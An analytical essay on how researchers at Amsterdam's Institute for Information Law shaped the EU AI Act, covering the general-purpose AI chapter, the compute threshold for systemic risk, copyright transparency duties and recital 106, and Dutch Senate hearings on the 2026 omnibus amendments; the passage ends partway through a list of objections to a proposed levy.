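# The influence of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR) on the EU AI Act and the rules for general-purpose AI

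## What is IViR, and how can its influence on EU law be judged?

The Institute for Information Law (IViR, from the Dutch Instituut voor Informatierecht) is part of the University of Amsterdam's law faculty. Its researchers study copyright, privacy, media law, online platforms and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. The institute has no formal role in making EU law, so its staff can influence that law only through persuasion. Several of them have tried to persuade the people who wrote and then amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

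Four researchers matter most here. Natali Helberger holds a university-wide chair in law and digital technology at Amsterdam. She writes about media, consumers and AI, and co-wrote a 2023 essay on how badly ChatGPT fitted the AI Act's risk categories. Martin Senftleben, professor of intellectual property law, and João Pedro Quintais, an associate professor, work on copyright, including when AI companies may train models on protected works. Kristina Irion, also an associate professor, works on data and trade law, and wrote a study of the trade-agreement clauses that stop governments from demanding a foreign company's source code.

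Much of this work is done in projects larger than the institute. AlgoSoc is a long-term Dutch research programme at several universities on public values in a society that leaves more and more decisions to algorithms. At the AI, Media and Democracy Lab in Amsterdam, lawyers work with communication scholars and computer scientists. Helberger is a director of both.

### The AI Act and its 2026 amendment

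The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The proposal took a risk-based approach, placing heavier duties on more dangerous uses of AI. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. It set requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight for high-risk systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or policing and those that serve as safety components of regulated products. Chatbot providers had to make sure people knew they were dealing with a machine. Most other systems had no new duties.

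A general-purpose AI model is hard to sort by use because the same model can draft a poem or rank job applicants. The 2021 proposal had no rules for such models. The member states added some in late 2022, the European Parliament wrote its own version in June 2023, and the negotiators agreed on a separate chapter in December 2023. All providers of these models must now document them and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm. The Dutch law professors Meuwese and Wolswinkel (2024) write in *De Europese AI-verordening* that the law grew steadily more complex as lawmakers tried to address criticism of its definition of AI, its treatment of AI as a product, and its lack of rules on generative AI.

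Parliament and the member states adopted the Act in June 2024. It entered into force that August, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, and those for regulated products in 2027.

They did not arrive on time. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, an amendment meant to simplify the Act and reduce the burden on companies. The last round of negotiations took place on 6 May 2026. The amendment has been in force since 27 July, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Among other changes, the Commission had also wanted to give its AI Office sole authority over AI systems built into very large online platforms and search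 engines, according to a Dutch government summary for the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

The Commission proposed a Digital Omnibus alongside it, and the two are easy to confuse. The Digital Omnibus amends data law, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and went through separate negotiations. IViR's letters to Dutch senators in 2026 were about the Digital Omnibus, so they provide little evidence of the institute's effect on the AI Act.

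### How scholars reach lawmakers, and how to tell whether it worked

Journal articles are the slowest way for legal scholars to reach lawmakers. A client that pays for a study, such as a consumer group or a ministry, has a reason to use it. Scholars can also sit on expert committees, for instance at the Council of Europe, the 46-state human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU. They can also answer the Commission's public consultations, write to members of parliament, or speak at hearings.

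None of this leaves much evidence behind. An official who picks up an idea from an article rarely adds a footnote, and a scholar whose wish came true may simply have been good at predicting. Four questions help to sort real influence from coincidence:

1. Did the proposal come before the change?
2. Does the legal text match the proposal in substance, and not just in vocabulary?
3. Do documents, such as amendments or records of debates, show that lawmakers used it?
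4. Had others proposed the same thing?

Whether others made the same proposal is the question most likely to weaken a claim of influence. EU digital laws attract hundreds of comments from companies, campaign groups, regulators and academics, and more than one of them has usually had the same sensible idea. In that case the institute may have helped, but the law would probably have been much the same without it. A lack of written records is only limited evidence that the institute had no influence, because much of EU lawmaking happens in meetings without public minutes.

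### An example: "digital asymmetry"

In 2021 BEUC, the umbrella group of Europe's consumer organisations, published a study of consumer protection in digital markets. Helberger and her IViR colleague Marijn Sax wrote it with Orla Lynskey, Hans-W. Micklitz, Peter Rott and Joanna Strycharz. Its central idea was "digital asymmetry", a lasting imbalance of power between people who use digital services and the companies that run them.

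BEUC soon adopted the idea in its own demands. Its 2022 position paper, *EU Consumer Protection 2.0*, divides the imbalance into three parts. The company controls the data and the environment in which people choose. The consumer has almost no bargaining power and can only accept the terms or leave. The company also knows a great deal about the consumer, who knows very little about how the service works. BEUC concluded that practically everyone online is vulnerable, whereas the older approach in consumer law reserves that word for groups such as children or the elderly. It also concluded that giving people more information to read would not help.

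A year later, in *Towards European Digital Fairness* (2023), its reply to a Commission review of consumer law, BEUC proposed legal changes based on the idea. It asked for EU law to recognise digital asymmetry by name, place the burden on companies to prove that their practices are lawful, and require them to owe consumers a duty of care. The footnotes cite the 2021 study for the full description of the concept.

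The timing, content and paper trail all point to influence, but only on BEUC, a lobby group that had published the study as part of its own research and advocacy project. BEUC's enthusiasm is therefore not independent evidence that the idea was persuasive. The general idea was also not new, since consumer law has always treated the consumer as the weaker party, as BEUC acknowledged. The study added an account of why digital services make that weakness structural.

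Legislation has been slower to adopt the idea. The AI Act bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways, but only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, which is much closer to the old approach than to the study's. In May 2026, five years after the study, Helberger and Sax were still making the case, this time for a planned EU consumer law. In *Digital Fairness Act*, a policy brief written with John Albert, they argued that exploiting digital asymmetry should count as a breach of the professional diligence that traders owe their customers (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026). They also said that the Commission's review had identified these structural asymmetries. If they are right, the Commission's analysis of the problem now includes the idea, although they were still asking for the remedy.

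### Consultations

No IViR response to the Commission's 2020, 2021, 2024 or 2025 consultations on the AI Act has been found. In July 2025 Irion did respond to a consultation on a related law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, through which the Commission hoped to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. She wrote as an individual academic with expertise in data centre policy and did not discuss the AI Act.

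In *Public consultation on the legislative proposal for a Cloud and AI Development Act*, Irion (2025) mainly objects that policymakers confuse energy efficiency with sustainability. The industry's usual measure, power usage effectiveness, reflects how much energy a data centre uses for things other than computing, such as cooling. A centre can do well on that measure and still run on fossil fuel. Irion thinks renewable energy certificates do not solve the problem, because a company can buy them without its data centre using renewable power. She wants every new data centre to run on fossil-free energy that is local, publicly verifiable and additional to what the grid already has.

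Irion also asked the Commission to write its existing goal of climate-neutral data centres by 2030 into the Act, and to add binding rules on water use and electronic waste. Her last request was that the EU and its member states use public money to support shared data centres for public bodies, schools, cultural institutions and civil society, instead of leaving construction entirely to private companies.

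The Commission presented its proposal on 3 June 2026, according to *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* (2026), a note by the law firm William Fry. The timing therefore allows for influence. But even a close match between the proposal and Irion's list would have to be interpreted cautiously, because others had already made part of her case. As Irion pointed out, the EU's Committee of the Regions had warned in 2022 that the available renewable energy could not absorb the growing demand from data centres.

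### Letters and hearings in The Hague

National parliaments do not vote on EU regulations, but they can press the national ministers who negotiate them. The Dutch Senate, the Eerste Kamer, paid unusual attention to the two omnibus proposals. It appointed two members, Mary Fiers and Cees van de Sanden, as rapporteurs to follow them, which it had never done for a file before.

IViR wrote to the Senate's digital affairs committee early, on 25 March 2026. In the letter, an assistant professor asked the committee to help remove a provision of the Digital Omnibus that limits people's right to see the data companies hold about them. Researchers depend on that right because volunteers use it to request their own data from online platforms and donate it to science, which lets scholars study the platforms' risks to society. The co-signatories included the heads of several national research organisations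 and the dean of the law faculty. The Senate blacked out the names in the published copy, but one signatory is listed as director of both AlgoSoc and the AI, Media and Democracy Lab, which suggests that Helberger signed.

Three weeks later, senators from the liberal party D66 asked the government whether it would prefer to see that same limit removed. Their question, recorded in the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een nader schriftelijk overleg* (2026), is weak evidence that the letter influenced them. They relied on the Dutch data protection authority, which had complained that the provision's criterion for "excessive" requests was unclear, and they did not mention IViR or data donation.

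On 28 April the rapporteurs spoke to scholars from the Open University and the University of Amsterdam. *Verslag van de rapporteurs van de Eerste Kamer* (Fiers and Van de Sanden, 2026) does not name them, so it is unclear whether the Amsterdam scholars came from IViR. Some may have, because one scholar raised the data donation argument, and the Eerste Kamer's register of incoming letters, *Lijst van ingekomen brieven* (2026), lists another IViR letter on exactly this subject, dated 1 May. But the scientific director of Amsterdam's school of communication research had co-signed the March letter, so the argument also had supporters elsewhere in the university.

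The scholars disagreed about the right of access. One saw no objection in principle to limiting it, since the GDPR's preamble already ties the right to checking whether a company handles data lawfully. Another replied that the Commission had produced no evidence of enough abuse to justify the limit. They agreed more about procedure. They said an omnibus is for technical changes, and changes as deep as a new definition of personal data need the ordinary legislative route and a proper impact assessment. Without an assessment, the EU's Court of Justice might later strike the law down.

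Apart from comments on procedure, they made only one point about the AI Omnibus. The AI Act requires companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, one of the few duties that also applies to systems that are not high-risk. The Commission wanted to replace it with a duty for governments and itself to promote such knowledge. One scholar objected that companies would lose a reason to train their staff, which could harm citizens when employees misuse a system and could also hurt the employees' own job prospects. Fiers and Van de Sanden also report that the data protection authority and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights raised much the same concern.

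The hearing came too late to have much chance of changing the AI Omnibus through the Senate. It took place eight days before the final negotiations, and the rapporteurs finished their report twelve days after those negotiations. At a debate on 26 May, the responsible state secretary, Willemijn Aerdts, admitted that the government should have informed the senators sooner. Van de Sanden used the experts' legal warning in that debate, but according to the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een mondeling overleg* (2026), he named only one of them, Alberto Alemanno, an EU law specialist from outside IViR. Aerdts answered that no hard legal rule required an impact assessment and that too few member states wanted to insist on one.

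The institute's researchers also do not all want the same thing. Ot van Daalen, a practising lawyer who also does research at IViR, thought the Digital Omnibus changed too little to be very alarming. *Europa moet uit het AI-slop* (van Daalen, 2026) examined three of its GDPR changes that were meant to make AI training easier. The new definition of personal data was meant to codify existing case law, and the member states had already deleted it in February. The legal basis for training largely confirmed what European regulators had accepted in 2024. Only an exception for sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, added something substantial. Van Daalen thinks that regulation may never have been Europe's main problem, and that Europe lacks serious public money for open, European AI models. The article came too late to explain the February deletion. At the May debate, the state secretary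 for justice partly credited the European data protection authorities for the member states' doubts about that definition.

### Who counts as IViR?

Van Daalen's two jobs show why the institute's contributions are hard to count. A reader may take an article by a practising lawyer as an IViR publication, a lawyer's opinion, or both. Helberger's chair belongs to the whole university, and AlgoSoc's researchers work at several universities, so a paper from that programme is not necessarily the institute's. The BEUC study had six authors, of whom Helberger and Sax were at IViR.

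Researchers also change institutions. Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who writes on AI and discrimination, took his doctorate at IViR and is now a professor in Nijmegen. His time at IViR influenced his later work, but it would be odd to credit the institute with all of it. The fairest rule is probably to credit the institution each author listed on the work, and to share credit for joint studies. This rule can't be applied when a parliament publishes a hearing report without names.

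## Did its criticism of the risk categories shape the rules on general-purpose AI?

If IViR influenced the rules on general-purpose AI, it most likely did so through one short essay. Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023) argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* that the Act's method of sorting AI by risk did not suit systems like ChatGPT. They published it on 16 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release and four months before the European Parliament voted on its version of the law. Nicholas Diakopoulos works at Northwestern University in the United States, so the essay was only partly IViR's work.

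### Why intended purpose was a problem

Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, a system's risk category depended on the use intended by the company offering it. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, counted this heavy reliance on intended purpose among the proposal's shortcomings.

ChatGPT has no intended purpose in this sense, so the customer decides whether the use is high-risk. Helberger and Diakopoulos thought this was too late to protect the public. By then the provider has chosen the data and trained the model, and any bias or privacy violation in the model can spread to every product that relies on it.

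The member states had tried to close the gap in December 2022. Their draft extended some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that might serve a high-risk purpose, but exempted providers that explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions. A company could in principle avoid these duties by forbidding customers to use its chatbot for hiring, policing and the other listed areas. Helberger and Diakopoulos concluded that providers' incentive to think about safety from the start was "potentially close to zero".

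Ignoring such disclaimers would have caused the opposite problem, and the two scholars saw a serious risk of over-regulation. Nobody can rule out that someone will use a general-purpose system in a high-risk area, so a strict reading would have made all of these systems high-risk. A company whose customers mostly wanted poems and film reviews would have had to meet requirements meant for software that screens job applicants.

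### What they proposed and what lawmakers adopted

Their main proposal was a separate "general-risk" category, with duties designed for general-purpose AI. The adopted Act comes close to this, with a separate chapter for these models (Articles 51 to 56). Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, find it unsurprising that such versatile systems got their own chapter. Its basic duties, such as documenting the model and informing the companies that build on it, apply regardless of how customers use the model, so providers can no longer avoid them by disclaiming high-risk uses. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

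The match is inexact because the Act's chapter covers models, while the essay was mostly about systems. A model is the trained component, and a system is the product that people use. Whether the high-risk rules apply to a system still depends on its intended purpose, as the European Parliamentary Research Service explained in a March 2024 briefing. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, calls this a blind spot because a company that builds a general-purpose product on a very powerful model is required to do little beyond labelling its output, unless the product counts as high-risk.

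Helberger and Diakopoulos also doubted that anyone could list the risks of generative AI in advance. They suggested that providers of "very large generative AI models" could have a duty comparable to Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms and search engines to check their algorithms regularly for harm to fundamental rights and society. Article 55 of the AI Act now requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. In *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, Kutterer (2024) analysed a leaked draft from December 2023 and found that it shared the DSA's structure, with general duties for all providers and heavier ones for the top tier.

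The two laws do not cover quite the same risks, however. Helberger and Diakopoulos worried about privacy, factual mistakes, disinformation and people relying too much on ChatGPT's legal knowledge. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Kutterer objected that most of the risks OpenAI reported for GPT-4 had already appeared in smaller models, which leaves it unclear whether they count as systemic. Carey found that the drafts of the code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the chapter, made it optional for companies to consider risks to fundamental rights.

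Their proposal on contracts had less success. OpenAI had listed riskier uses, including therapy, finance and news, and imposed extra conditions on customers in those fields. The terms of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, banned medical advice. Helberger and Diakopoulos thought such rules useful, but they noted that a provider usually knows more than its customers, has more bargaining power and has an incentive to limit its own liability. They wanted regulators to examine whether the terms were fair and adequate. The chapter on general-purpose models does not require such a review. The leaked draft did require providers to describe their usage policies in the documentation, but this was a weaker requirement.

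Their last concern was "extraction fairness", meaning whether companies should exploit work on a huge scale without its creators' knowledge, permission, credit or payment. The Act requires a copyright policy and a public summary of training content, which partly address knowledge and permission, but the chapter creates no right to payment.

### Counting users or counting computation

The AI Act differs most clearly from the DSA in how it sets the threshold for heavier duties. The DSA's threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, while the AI Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10^25 calculations.

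The usual rough estimate of training computation multiplies the speed of the computers by the time they spent on training. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second and reach the threshold of 10^25 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The model would be just below the threshold after four weeks of training and above it after thirty days, even if only a handful of customers ever used it. A model trained with a tenth of that computation could serve 50 million Europeans without triggering the presumption.

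The Commission can still designate the smaller model. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this decision, including the model's size, training data, autonomy and reach. The Commission can presume a wide reach if the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. User numbers therefore matter under the AI Act too, but mainly when the Commission chooses to consider them.

This difference weakens the case that the essay shaped the rules. Helberger and Diakopoulos never defined "very large", but their argument started from the scale of use, and they cited ChatGPT's 100 million users. The computation threshold has another origin. Kutterer traces the idea to AI governance researchers, some of whom had suggested 10^26 operations as an example in July 2023, and reports that negotiators considered figures from 10^21 to 10^26. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*,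 attributes the final number mainly to politics, saying that France and Germany lobbied to keep their start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below the threshold.

### Who else had asked for these rules?

The gap in the proposal was already known by 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, had responded to the Commission's consultation in August 2021. According to Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, it and others warned then that the draft had no way of dealing with general-purpose AI. Uuk is the institute's head of European policy and has an obvious interest in this account, but later documents support it. The institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), published nine months before the essay, asked for providers to "regularly assess" whether their systems had created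 new risks. It also reported that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had suggested a version of the institute's proposal to cover these systems by default.

The member states were working on the problem too. A Slovenian draft of November 2021 had an article on general-purpose systems, but Kutterer reads it as explicitly excluding them. France, which chaired the negotiations among the governments next, instead proposed duties for such systems. The governments discussed its text on 17 May 2022, as Agence Europe reported in *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*.

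But these earlier plans mostly extended the high-risk rules. The Future of Life Institute wanted providers to meet those rules "to the fullest extent possible" and to have an outside body check their systems before sale. Helberger and Diakopoulos proposed a separate category with its own duties and monitoring based on the DSA, and that combination is closer to the final law.

At the end of March 2023, about eleven weeks before the vote, Madiega (2023), of Parliament's research service, summarised the essay's proposals for a separate category and DSA-style monitoring in *General-purpose artificial intelligence*, a background note for members. Madiega also covers three other groups of academics and policy researchers, but credits none of them with the monitoring idea. The closest proposal is from Hacker, Engel and Mauer, who also looked to the DSA but wanted its content moderation rules, such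 as procedures for reporting illegal material, and thought the AI Act should concentrate on high-risk applications.

This is the best evidence of influence, and it shows only that the idea was available to members of Parliament. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2023), a longer briefing from June, did not mention the essay, though it listed the March note as further reading. The research service's March 2024 briefing cited Helberger and others for a different proposal, which was to give citizens additional rights they could use against harm from AI.

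Members were also hearing from others. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, published a brief with several other experts and more than 50 signatories. They wanted the Act to cover the development of general-purpose AI and opposed letting developers avoid responsibility with a standard disclaimer. The brief came out two months after the essay, so it cannot have been the source of the essay's ideas, but it could have influenced the June vote as much or more. In *General-Purpose AI regulation*, Palaskas studied Parliament's role through documents, interviews and a survey. Palaskas's preliminary findings are that Parliament's negotiators presented general-purpose AI as a systemic risk for which the original developers should be responsible, and drew on civil society and Parliament's own earlier resolutions.

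Parliament's text of June 2023 did not follow the essay closely. It required developers to assess and reduce risks to health, rights, the environment and democracy, but it put these duties under the heading for high-risk uses. The separate systemic-risk tier came out of the final negotiations in December. According to Kutterer, proposals from the Commission and from Spain, which then chaired the governments' side, guided that deal. The Commission's proposal was not public when Kutterer wrote, so outsiders could not check where its ideas came from. The Commission had also proposed the DSA itself, so it would have known about that law without the essay.

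The essay appeared early enough to influence the rules, and its arguments match them fairly closely, but there is no sign that the people who wrote the final text used it. Its most plausible influence is modest, in that it may have helped make the comparison with the DSA familiar in Parliament. Lawmakers would probably have regulated these models without it, and they took the computation threshold from another source.

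### Is the result still risk-based law?

The early reception was friendly, with some criticism. Open Future, which works on open-source policy, mostly summarised the essay in *Helberger and Diakopoulos on the AI Act and ChatGPT* (2023) and recommended it as relevant to open-source AI. Its one reservation was about contracts, because it thought that licences restricting harmful uses might help to govern AI alongside regulation. Gstrein and colleagues later cited the essay as part of the debate over whether general-purpose AI needed its own rules, and for the claim that ChatGPT had surprised EU lawmakers. Uuk disputes that claim, since critics had pointed out the gap well before ChatGPT.

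The most serious objection is to the resulting rules more than to the essay. In the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, Ebers argues that a special regime for general-purpose models contradicts the idea of risk-based law. Such a law should regulate applications, not the underlying technology, and should start from harms whose probability and severity can be estimated. Ebers thinks "systemic risk" is too vague for that because it refers to effects on the market or on society as a whole. Providers cannot tell from the Act which risks they are supposed to reduce. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, supported the research, which Ebers describes as independent.

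Helberger and Diakopoulos also thought that general-purpose AI did not fit the Act's original approach, but they wanted to change the approach and keep the regulation.

Part of the best reply comes from Ebers's own account of what risk-based law requires. Ebers writes that nobody can reliably assess a new technology's risks in advance, so companies and regulators must keep monitoring it and correct their earlier judgments. The essay's argument for regular monitoring is very similar. There is also a good case for acting at the level of the model. One flaw in a general-purpose system can affect hundreds of products, as the Future of Life Institute pointed out in 2022. The total harm may be large even if each use carries only a small risk. The developer can often correct the flaw once, whereas its customers would have to work around it hundreds of times. Kutterer concluded, before Ebers's article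 appeared, that the new tier broadened the risk-based approach without abandoning it. The tier's heavier duties fall on a few companies and benefit everyone who builds on their models.

This reply does not justify the threshold. Ebers and Kutterer both note that smaller models can outperform larger ones, so the amount of computation is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is and will probably become a worse one. Carey adds that the Act classifies a model as either posing systemic risk or not, with no levels in between, which is hard to reconcile with matching duties to risk. Ebers's objection is therefore much stronger against the way the Act selects models than against having special rules for them. Carey, who shares many of these criticisms, still considers regulation of general-purpose AI essential.

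### The systemic-risk rules in 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Uuk wrote in July 2026 that its enforcement powers would begin on 2 August. These powers allow it to demand information, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models already on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

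In practice, much depends on the code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 after nearly a thousand companies, experts and other groups took part in drafting it. More than twenty providers have signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Carey objects that the companies whose models create the risks helped to decide which risks count.

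The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules, had more than 125 staff by July 2026, and a panel of 60 independent experts can alert it to new systemic risks. The office's safety unit deals with dangers such as large-scale cyberattacks and chemical or biological threats. Helberger and Diakopoulos had mentioned cybersecurity, but most of their examples were of more ordinary risks, such as a person trusting a chatbot's legal advice.

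## How far did lawmakers follow its work on copyright and AI training?

The AI Act's copyright rules changed considerably between the European Parliament's draft of spring 2023 and the deal negotiators reached that December. Quintais criticised the draft early, and several of the changes match what he wanted, though other people wanted most of them too.

### Why owners need to know what is in the training data

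Copyright matters to AI developers because training involves copying. A company collects text and pictures from the web, then stores and processes them. Under EU law, it needs the copyright owners' permission for these copies unless an exception applies.

A 2019 EU directive created two exceptions for text and data mining, which means analysing text and data automatically to find patterns. Article 3 allows research organisations and heritage institutions to copy works for scientific research. Article 4 allows anyone to copy works for any kind of mining, as long as they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out. For works on the open web, the opt-out must be machine-readable so that programs that collect web pages, called crawlers, can recognise it.

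An illustrator who puts such an opt-out on her website cannot check whether an AI company respected it unless she knows what the company trained on. A few training datasets are public. In *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, Quintais (2023) cited one company's report that its tool had removed more than a billion artworks from the training set of the image generator Stable Diffusion. But some of the larger commercial developers have been very reluctant to describe their data, as Paul Keller wrote in Open Future's *A first look at the copyright relevant parts* (2023).

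Quintais and his IViR colleague Bernt Hugenholtz had already co-written a study for the Commission, *Trends and Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which concluded that Europe did not need immediate changes to copyright or patent law. The study was about works and inventions made with the help of AI, so it is an unlikely source for the later duties on training data.

### From Parliament's draft to Article 53

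Quintais published his criticism on 9 May 2023, two days before the expected committee vote on a leaked draft. The draft required providers of generative AI to publish a summary of their use of copyright-protected training data. Quintais wrote that nobody could comply if this meant listing all or most of the protected works and their owners. Copyright protects almost anything with a little originality, including ordinary photographs and blog posts. Owners do not have to register their works, the owner may differ from country to country, and ownership records are poor.

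He wanted lawmakers to decide what kind of transparency would make opt-outs work. He proposed giving copyright owners access to the datasets and encouraging AI companies to develop opt-out standards with the owners. He also suggested a softer duty for providers to make their best efforts to document how they handle copyrighted material. He deliberately did not address whether a duty covering only copyrighted material made sense.

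Parliament adopted its position in June, and Creative Commons' *European Parliament Gives Green Light to AI Act* (2023) quotes the wording. The December negotiations then produced the two duties now in Article 53(1)(c) and (d).

| Text | What the public summary must cover | Separate duty on opt-outs |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked draft, spring 2023 | "the use of training data protected under copyright law" | None |
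| Parliament's position, June 2023 | The same, but the summary must be "sufficiently detailed" | None |
| AI Act as adopted | All content used for training, following a template from the AI Office | A policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and respect opt-outs |

The extension to all training content owes little to Quintais, who had set that question aside. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, had called for a general transparency duty in April 2023, and Quintais quoted its demand in his article. In December, COMMUNIA wrote that lawmakers had "listened to our calls". Campaigners have reason to overstate their successes, but the timing and content of the change are consistent with this claim. Keller also considered the change a clear improvement, because developers no longer had to separate protected works from unprotected ones.

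On the level of detail, lawmakers ended up close to Quintais's view. Parliament's phrase "sufficiently detailed" had only made the duty vaguer. In the last weeks of negotiations, a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law) made clear that providers could name their main datasets and describe the other sources in general terms. That rules out the work-by-work list he had called impossible. But others also raised this objection. The law firm Freshfields pointed to the lack of a copyright register and the differences between national laws. COMMUNIA argued that developers could not name the author, owner or title of every work. In October 2023, COMMUNIA and Creative Commons made a similar point together in the *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023), published by Creative Commons.

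The duty to have a copyright policy resembles Quintais's best-efforts proposal. COMMUNIA claimed some credit for the duty because it had urged lawmakers in November 2023 to focus on how developers comply with opt-outs. But the idea was already circulating in October, when COMMUNIA and Creative Commons jointly welcomed a proposal to make developers disclose their compliance policies.

Quintais was early and mostly right, but nothing in these documents shows that lawmakers relied on him. They also left out the most demanding part of his proposal, access to the datasets themselves.

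### Gaps in the adopted rules

After the Act's adoption, Quintais (2025) found in *Generative AI, copyright and the AI Act* that the new copyright duties apply to companies that provide general-purpose models, but usually not to the organisations that collect the data. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled a dataset that commercial image generators have used. In September 2024 a Hamburg court rejected a photographer's claim against LAION because it counted as a research organisation, which under Article 3 can ignore opt-outs. The AI Act's copyright duties do not apply to LAION either, unless it also provides a model.

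The Act also does not specify what a copyright policy has to achieve. Providers might have to comply with copyright law, make a reasonable effort to comply, or only have a document called a policy. Quintais thinks the last reading would be unsatisfactory. It is also unclear which opt-outs count. The Hamburg court suggested in passing that a sentence in a website's terms of service might be enough, whereas Quintais argues that a machine must be able to interpret the opt-out. On his view, most of the public opt-out declarations by European collecting societies, which license works on behalf of many authors, have no legal effect.

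Enforcement is another weakness for authors, because only the Commission can enforce these duties and any fines go to public funds. An author who wants compensation must still sue for copyright infringement, and a breach of the AI Act does not by itself prove infringement. The published summary may help the author's case, however, because it can show where a company got its data and whether it had lawful access.

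Creative-industry groups wanted far more. While the Act was under negotiation, fifteen organisations demanded that companies keep strict records and prove they had trained their AI lawfully, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, fifteen creative industry organisations want stricter provisions on system transparency*. CSPLA (2024), a French advisory body on copyright, later argued that even the adopted text leaves room for a list of the protected content used.

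Quintais's impossibility argument only partly answers them. It is convincing against a list of every work and its owner, but a company can record which web addresses it copied, and when, without knowing who owns the content. A better argument against publishing such a record comes from the recital, under which the summary should be "comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed".

### Training abroad and recital 106

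Quintais's most distinctive work concerns recital 106. Under this recital, anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market should have a policy that respects EU copyright law, wherever the training took place. The aim is to stop companies from gaining an advantage by training in countries with looser rules.

Quintais illustrates the problem with a case from the legal scholar Alexander Peukert, in which a company does all its copying and training in Japan. Suppose its data include pictures by a Dutch photographer who had opted out. Japanese law gives developers considerable room to copy works for analysis, so the company has probably broken no law there. It then offers the model in the Netherlands.

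If the photographer sues, a Dutch court may not have jurisdiction, because the copying happened elsewhere. If the court hears the case, it will have to judge the copying under Japanese law, and she will probably lose. Offering the finished model in the Netherlands does not help her, because no further mining takes place there.

The AI Act might still apply. If the Commission follows recital 106, it could decide that the company's policy fails to respect EU opt-outs. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. The photographer would receive none of this money, and the company would be penalised for breaching copyright rules that never applied to its training.

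*Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2024) argues that this outcome is legally unsound, because a recital can explain a binding rule but cannot create one. The binding rule, Article 53(1)(c), only requires providers to have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and that law does not normally govern copying in Japan.

Defenders of the recital treat it as a condition for entering the market. The EU often sets requirements for imported products, including ones made entirely abroad. Keller thought the provision seemed necessary because training can take place far from Europe, though he was unsure whether it would work. This is a good argument for having such a rule, but it does not show that the Act's binding text contains one. Quintais has the stronger legal argument, but whether the EU should have such a rule remains an open question.

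COMMUNIA had questioned how EU copyright law could apply to training abroad in December 2023, before Quintais added a detailed legal analysis. He also took part in the discussions on the code of practice as an independent expert, which gave him direct access to the people working on the rules. The first two drafts of the code suggested what he called "voluntary extraterritoriality", in which companies would promise to respect EU opt-outs even when the copying took place elsewhere. He thought this a promising solution. The third draft weakened those suggestions and no longer mentioned recital 106. This change is hard to credit to Quintais because it moved away from the approach he had recommended, although he later called the drafters' silence prudent.

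### Would any of this get authors paid?

Helberger and Diakopoulos had included payment in their idea of "extraction fairness", but the AI Act creates no right to it. In theory, opt-outs can still lead to payment, because an owner who opts out can demand a fee for permission. OpenAI has signed agreements with publishers including Axel Springer and Le Monde. But authors have often transferred their rights to a publisher, which then decides whether to opt out and receives the fee. Quintais found no evidence that these deals had raised individual creators' incomes.

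Collective licences, which a collecting society negotiates for many authors, have their own problems. These societies mostly work within one country and may never have acquired the right to license works for AI training. They would also have to check each work for an opt-out. Even GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and any one society's members would have written very little of that. Quintais sees more promise in collective bargaining, which American actors' and writers' unions have used to limit the use of AI, but says that European copyright scholars have hardly studied it.

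His IViR colleague Senftleben has the same doubts about opt-outs and proposed a levy in 2023. As Quintais describes it, companies whose AI produces substitutes for human literary and artistic work would pay a percentage of their revenue. Collecting societies would spend the money on financial support, training and new opportunities for authors. A 2% levy, for example, would cost an image generator with €100 million in revenue €2 million. Nobody would have to work out whose pictures had influenced which output.

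Quintais has four objections:

- The levy does not depend on any use of protected works, which makes it a tax and not a copyright payment.
- It is unclear what harm it compensates, so nobody can calculate a fair rate.
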